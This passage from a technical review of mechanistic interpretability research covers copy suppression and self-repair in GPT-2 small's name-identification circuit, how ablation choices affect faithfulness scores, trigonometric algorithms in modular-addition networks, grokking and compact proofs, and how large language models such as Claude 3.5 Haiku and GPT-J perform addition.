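They describe a three-step process. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again. Suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it even though it is correct.

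The weights support this account. With a token's unembedding vector as the query, the head's QK matrix gave the highest score to that same token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the OV matrix lowered most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary text remained.

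This is one of the few cases where researchers have explained most of what a component does across ordinary text. But they didn't explain how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context. They also tested the QK matrix on simplified inputs that don't fully match the real ones.

Copy suppression also explains part of the response to ablation. When the name movers are ablated, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they subtract less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after this ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and the backup heads used a different mechanism.

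*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tested the same negative and backup heads by swapping the outputs of two name movers at several strengths. It concludes that the later heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, so their change after an ablation is not a repair triggered by damage. This fits copy suppression, in which the head follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

Compensation of this kind also occurs in other models and tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it in factual recall, where removing one attention layer made another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports it in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Some of it came from the normalisation step before the unembedding,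 which rescales the residual stream and so changes the effect of every remaining component.

It's unclear why models develop this ability. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Prompts that break the algorithm

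An explanation should predict how a model behaves on new inputs. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by removing repeated names, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the final sentence. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

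The prediction was correct in direction, although the researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete, because it gives no answer when both names repeat, yet the model still chose correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. It did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

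| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The figures are logit differences. On the prompts with three occurrences of "Mary", the circuit scored about 2.6 times as high as the model.

The ablation caused this result. The original circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so the test replaces their outputs at a repeated "Mary" with averages. The S-inhibition heads then receive no signal that "Mary" was repeated, so they suppress "John" every time, and the ablation in effect determines the answer. In the intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

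Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits needed only ten more connections for each additional "Mary", and they recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. Some S-inhibition heads still favour the second "John", which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, favours whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the indirect object. No one has explained how these influences combine, so researchers seem to have found the right heads without fully working out the rule they implement.

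### Failures on ordinary prompts

An average can also hide failures on standard prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases. They replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from another prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. The divergence is zero when the two assign identical probabilities to every next token, and grows as their predictions move apart.

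In one test, both prompts had the same place and object. Over a million pairs, the mean divergence was 0.59 but the maximum was 8.83. For example, on a prompt about Alicia and Steven that ended with "Steven gave a kiss to", the model's top prediction was "Alicia" and the circuit's was "Steven". The divergence never exceeded 0.60 in the equivalent test of a published circuit for a different task in the same model, choosing a plausible end year for an event.

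The circuit did much worse when the replacement activity came from a prompt with any place and object. The mean divergence rose to 5.15, and in many of the worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this a fair test, because the proposed algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. However, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it penalises the circuit for failing to predict a name at all, which the circuit wasn't meant to explain. The examples in which the circuit picks the wrong name are stronger evidence against it.

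The failures were worst with "kiss" and "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify those parts. Their prompts used only eight objects, so other objects may cause similar failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also goes beyond average scores by testing whether the circuit agrees with the model on individual prompts.

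### Scores that depend on the ablation

A faithfulness score depends on how researchers carry out the ablation as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to replace a unit's whole output or only individual connections
- what to replace it with
- whether to do so at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one
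- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads in the indirect-object circuit, but they measured faithfulness by ablating whole heads, which left other connections within the circuit intact. The 87% faithfulness score therefore applies to the set of heads, not to the specific connections between them.

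The choice of replacement also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because an average over the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that one name repeats. A circuit without duplicate-token heads might then have looked adequate. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes of this kind often altered scores substantially, for this circuit and others. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a full description of the method.

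### One circuit or several

The original circuit covers both prompts that name the indirect object first and prompts that name the subject first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Whenever a head attended to a token, they looked for "signals", the smallest pieces of earlier components' outputs whose removal would make that attention disappear. They then repeated the search on the components that produced those signals.

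GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first. Many signals were the same in both groups, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". This signal made head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, it can't be the second item, and the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

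This complicates the three-step algorithm. For one word order, the model seems to identify the right name partly by its place in the pair and partly by ruling out the repeated name. The evidence for what each signal means is only suggestive, because language models wrote and scored the descriptions. In GPT-2 small, the descriptions of 63% of signals fitted better than chance in a statistical test. The grouping also varies between models. In Pythia-160M, circuits differed more by the wording of the sentence than by the order of the names.

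*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found similar variation with another method. The researchers created several versions of the task, changing features such as the number of people or the sentence structure, and searched for a circuit for each. They then paired related versions and tested each circuit on the other version's prompts. In GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits transferred in six of the seven pairs, and neither did in the seventh.

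Repeated searches on the same prompts can select different connections, so different connections alone would be weak evidence of different mechanisms. These results are stronger evidence because they measure performance. But when only one circuit in a pair transfers, the result is ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other. The evidence is clearest when neither circuit transfers, which Rai and colleagues found in only seven of 136 pairs across four tasks and three models.

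They also showed that a circuit's high faithfulness score does not guarantee that the model uses the same mechanism on every prompt in a dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition failed on a task about which object is in which box, and a circuit for the box task failed on addition. Yet a single circuit found using an equal mix of both tasks recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box task.

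Nainani and colleagues found that the model uses the same 26 heads on altered prompts. This is compatible with these findings because the same heads can receive different information through different connections. The algorithm may therefore change between prompts while the list of heads stays the same.

Conversely, a circuit may not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits for six tasks, including this one, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how much accuracy on each task fell when they ablated its own circuit, and compared this with the drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. If circuits were specific, ablating a task's own circuit would reduce accuracy much more. For circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the search method.

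Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they varied so much between prompts that the neurons common to most prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The indirect-object task was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit didn't change the models' accuracy at all. This may be because the task depends heavily on moving information between positions, which neurons can't do.

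Li and Subramani didn't test GPT-2 small or the 26-head circuit. Much of the overlap between their circuits came from MLP layers, which the 26-head circuit leaves out. In one model, MLP layers were 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks. Their finding of low specificity therefore doesn't apply directly to the 26 heads.

Those heads have more general roles, though. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and backup heads also promote the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no names or grammar. Li and Subramani report that an earlier study of GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, found that 78% of the heads in the indirect-object circuit also contributed to a task about the colours of objects. That study took the overlap as a sign that both tasks use the same algorithm. The overlap could also mean that many different tasks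 use the same heads for copying.

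## Modular addition in a small trained network

In modular addition, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 5 + 4 mod 7 is 2. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses a name left out the MLPs and most of the weights. Researchers have explained far more of the networks that do only modular addition, partly because they can run one on every possible input.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and gives its answer as 113 logits at the "=" position. It has a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

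### The trigonometric algorithm

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. Sums of p or more wrap around because a full turn leads back to the same point. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency k. The angle between one number and the next is w = 2πk/p, so the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).

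According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds in four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply and combine these values:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score
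   cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))
4. The same weights add up the scores from all the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of full turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b mod p.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives

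cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of 2, the correct answer. The candidates then get these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
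| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.62. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers in a different order, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 3. The right answer scores highest at both frequencies, but the wrong answers that come second are different at each. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score only 0.40.

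Using several frequencies matters even more when p is 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Step 2 is the hardest to implement, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do this. In each head, the attention from "=" to a closely followed the form ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave with a single frequency. Almost all the remaining attention went to b. If the head copies v(a) from one position and v(b) from the other, its output is

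½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b))

Multiplying out the last part gives terms such as g(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b.

Only two of the four heads worked this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The attention patterns of the other two cancelled out, so together they just strengthened the embeddings. This implies that the products for the remaining three frequencies came from the MLP.

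### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues used Fourier transforms, which split a series of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciable in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The matrix that converts the MLP's neurons into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

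Ablations showed that the network depended on these patterns. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

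Four more networks trained from different random starting weights used the same algorithm, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies. This training setup therefore seems to produce the algorithm regularly.

This is a level-three explanation for most of the network, but it is incomplete for the MLP. The formulas describe each neuron's output but don't show how 512 simple neurons jointly produce cos(w(a+b)).

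### Grokking

The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but it still failed on the other pairs. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures:

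- Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits. It falls when the algorithm begins to work, even if other activity still spoils the network's answers.
- Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It stays low while the network relies on memory, and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

During memorisation, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network wasn't yet using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, test loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the algorithm formed. Test loss didn't drop until epochs 9,400 to 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised.

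The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. The trigonometric algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

These measures have limited use for prediction because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would occur. According to Barez and colleagues, a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) did lead to new predictions. It treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and it correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability to generalise (ungrokking)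 or acquire it only partly (semi-grokking).

The algorithm may take shape even earlier than the progress measures suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined small MLPs trained with so many wrong labels that they failed to generalise. The researchers extracted the phase of each wave in the weights (how far it is shifted) and used the phases to build idealised networks. These reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. However, the idealised networks contain structure that the researchers supplied, so the result doesn't show that the originals held a nearly working algorithm.

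*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) studies how the waves arise in networks with a single hidden layer. It proves that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output phases dominates. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies the network uses. The main proofs use neurons that square their input, which are easier to analyse than the usual ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged).

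A more basic question is why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition. It argues that explanations should derive the waves from the training data, and that an analysis that decomposes the weights into waves from the start already assumes part of the answer.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the "clock" and showed that a slightly different network can use another. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that a and b always received equal weight. The heads in these networks can't multiply anything. They can only average the two embeddings, which gives the point halfway between a and b:

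midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the circle's centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the line's direction, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The MLP still has to double the angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for c becomes

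|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor weakens the algorithm when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. In the p = 7 example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 6 and 3, so the right answer's lead shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08. Frequency 2 has a factor of 0.90 for 6 and 3, and adding it raises their lead to 0.76. The trained network's accuracy likewise rose from 32.8% with only its main circle to 91.4% with three circles.

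When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They then varied attention strength between fixed and normal. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks appeared to use both algorithms at once.

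These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Of the transformers that solved the task, 34% of one-layer ones and 6–12% of deeper ones met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for a clean circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks for later work.

### The MLP as an approximate integral

Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and shown that it doubles the angle, but this didn't explain how its weights do so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this for pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. A neuron's input is a wave with some phase φ, and its effect on the logits is a wave with phase 2φ. The phases of the neurons at a given frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

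Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ contributes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) to the score of c. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. A real MLP has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up thin rectangles under the curve, one per neuron. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the approximation was off by only 3–5%.

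The same regularities appeared in many but not all of the 151 trained networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Of those 100, 78 clearly showed the doubled phase at all their main frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases.

Yip and colleagues also found that the full logits of their supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which supports the right answer exactly when a and b are nearly opposite and the pizza algorithm is weak. Zhong and colleagues had seen these doubled frequencies but judged them unimportant to the network's predictions. They had isolated single circles, which removed this correction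 from their comparison.

He and colleagues give a related account for networks without attention. Suppose each neuron squares its input, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and its output again has phase 2φ. When the phases are evenly spread, averaging over the neurons at one frequency leaves

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

All other terms cancel. The network therefore gives the right answer the highest score, but it also scores 2a and 2b above the other wrong answers. For 5 + 4 mod 7, these are 3 and 1. With all three possible frequencies, the right answer scores 1.25, these two score 0.375 each, and the rest score −0.5.

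### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

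The neurons at one frequency respond when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. These groups have soft edges, so they are not exact remainder classes, but combining a few frequencies still identifies one answer. McCracken and colleagues therefore call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their theorem implies that six random frequencies are enough for at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. The trained networks followed the logarithmic pattern over a wide range of p, including non-prime values. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, and accuracy held up across many training settings,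 but in deeper transformers the later layers needed more complicated waves than the first.

The one exception to the logarithmic pattern was MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used every available frequency. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers didn't know why. They also couldn't say how many neurons each frequency needs.

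McCracken and colleagues' account is more general partly because it is more abstract. They compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Two networks can likewise share the algorithm but compute its steps differently, so this account doesn't replace the ones by Nanda and Yip.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and, for one frequency in each, plotted the inputs to the neurons for every pair of numbers. A clock should place these points on a circle and a pizza should fill a disc, but both networks produced a disc.

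This conflicts with the evidence that two heads in Nanda's network multiply waves. The proof by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumes that each neuron in the first layer receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products, which they found to be true of nearly all the networks they tested. In Nanda's network, three of the five frequencies also seem to have reached the MLP without products, as in the pizza algorithm, so the network may have used a mixture of the two algorithms.

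These revisions have changed the account of the intermediate layers more than the claims that the network uses waves and that its final score is cos(w(a+b−c)). *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in a very different type of network, an image generator trained on pictures of numbers. The generator grokked modular addition and combined periodic features in the same trigonometric way.

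### Compact proofs

The debate over the Clock and Pizza algorithms shows that several explanations can fit a network's activity well. A level-four guarantee, or compact proof, is a stricter test.

The 151 transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* had to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

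A proof in this setting establishes a statement such as "this network, with these weights, is right on at least 95% of all inputs". Researchers use the explanation to decide which cases they can skip, but the proof doesn't directly show that the explanation is true. Anything left unexplained is treated as the worst case, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak or the proof require a lot of computation, but it can't make the guarantee false.

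The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. The researchers proved that if a network is right on certain simpler lists, it must be right on mixtures of them. For the list 50, 12, 30, 7, the simpler lists include 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. Checking only lists with at most three different numbers avoids most of the checking. Shorter proofs also rely on the attention a number receives depending mainly on its size, and hardly at all on the last number in the list.

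| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every list | none | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler lists | how the attention head and the direct path combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check worst cases | also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Same, with a better estimate | also which parts barely vary with some inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |

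The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. Knowing more about the mechanism made shorter proofs possible, but these gave weaker guarantees because they relied on more worst-case assumptions. In the last two rows, the proofs are about the same length, but the better account of the mechanism doubles the guarantee. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on a number's size, and their guarantees tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to the truth.

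Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to a harder task related to modular addition. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, their networks had to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Earlier papers had proposed two conflicting explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either. They then found structure that both explanations had missed and built a new explanation from it. The resulting proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

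Modular addition has only partly reached this level. Yip and colleagues proved that the MLP in their main network approximates the integral with an error of at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The time to compute this bound grows only linearly with the number of neurons, and any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real. But the bound is more than ten times the actual error of 3–5%, and it applies to the MLP's calculation, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

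Guarantees therefore exist for whole networks that find the largest number in a list and for ones that combine rearrangements. *Evaluating Explanations*, from May 2025, cites only three papers that use compact proofs. The networks in the two papers described here each had either one layer of attention or one layer of neurons, but not both.

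## Ordinary addition in large language models

Nanda's and Yip's networks did only modular addition. A language model learns to add only because adding helps it predict text, and it uses the same weights for many other tasks. Most research covers sums of two numbers below 100. Many models treat each of these numbers and their sum as single tokens, so they must produce the whole answer in one run, without written working.

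### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". Both papers use an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The features come from a second network trained to imitate the model's MLPs.

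The model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit in parallel:

- Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60". This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Another path estimates the sum somewhat more precisely. Together, the paths favour 95, because the other numbers ending in 5 are further from 92. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, and the model doesn't need to carry a 1.

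Some features respond to a combination of inputs, such as 6 and 9, and the researchers call these lookup-table features. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity at "=" on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. In these operand plots, a feature for one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes. A feature for the sum produces diagonal lines, because a + b is constant along a diagonal. The 6 + 9 feature produces regularly spaced dots. Researchers usually label a feature from a sample of texts, but an operand plot covers every sum in this range.

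The lookup step is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total exceeds a threshold. If a feature reads a and b directly, its total above the threshold has the form g(a) + h(b), and therefore

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature adds one score for the first number and another for the second, and responds when the total is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four scores. It therefore can't respond only when the sum is 5. The model can avoid this problem by first detecting particular combinations of numbers and then grouping those with the same result.

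Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which is the result of keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit from 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The experiments support the separation into two paths better than they support exact predictions of the model's answers.

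Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense given the operand plots, so the scheme isn't specific to 36 + 59. This is a partial level-three explanation, but of the imitation network rather than Haiku itself. The imitation network reconstructed Haiku's MLP outputs with an average error of about 22%. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads fetch the two numbers.

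The last-digit features don't depend on this method. Arora and colleagues found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that play a similar role. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron's contribution distinguished a random sum ending in that digit from a random sum ending in another digit at least 90% of the time. Automatically generated labels mostly didn't describe this role. For example, the label for a neuron that detects sums ending in 7 mentioned years and US presidents.

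### Addition outside arithmetic problems

The 6 + 9 feature is also active in text without a plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where an observation started at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45.

Another example is predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contained five kinds of features from the simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 features with 9 + 9 features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6 + 9 features therefore help calculate the year.

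The result of an addition can also be an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the multiplication over the default answer.

The model describes its method quite differently. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

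### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the same 10,000 sums correctly. In all three, the residual stream at a number's token fits a formula with one straight line and four circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

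Here C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The line represents the number's size. The numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a point on the circle with period 10, so this circle encodes the last digit. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, and the researchers also call the version with four circles a helix.

One experiment tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by patching the first number from one sum into another and measuring the rise in the logit of the first sum's answer. Patching in the model's actual activations raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix, which has only nine dimensions, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a standard compression method with nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than this compression on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

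Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27 convert this helix into logits for the answer.

Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching them all. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the sums. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

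They call this the clock algorithm, after the one in small networks, but for the third step they showed only which layers produce the new helix, not how. They suspect the layers use the trigonometric identity for the cosine of a sum. The helix for a + b explained less of the behaviour in Llama, which may use additional methods.

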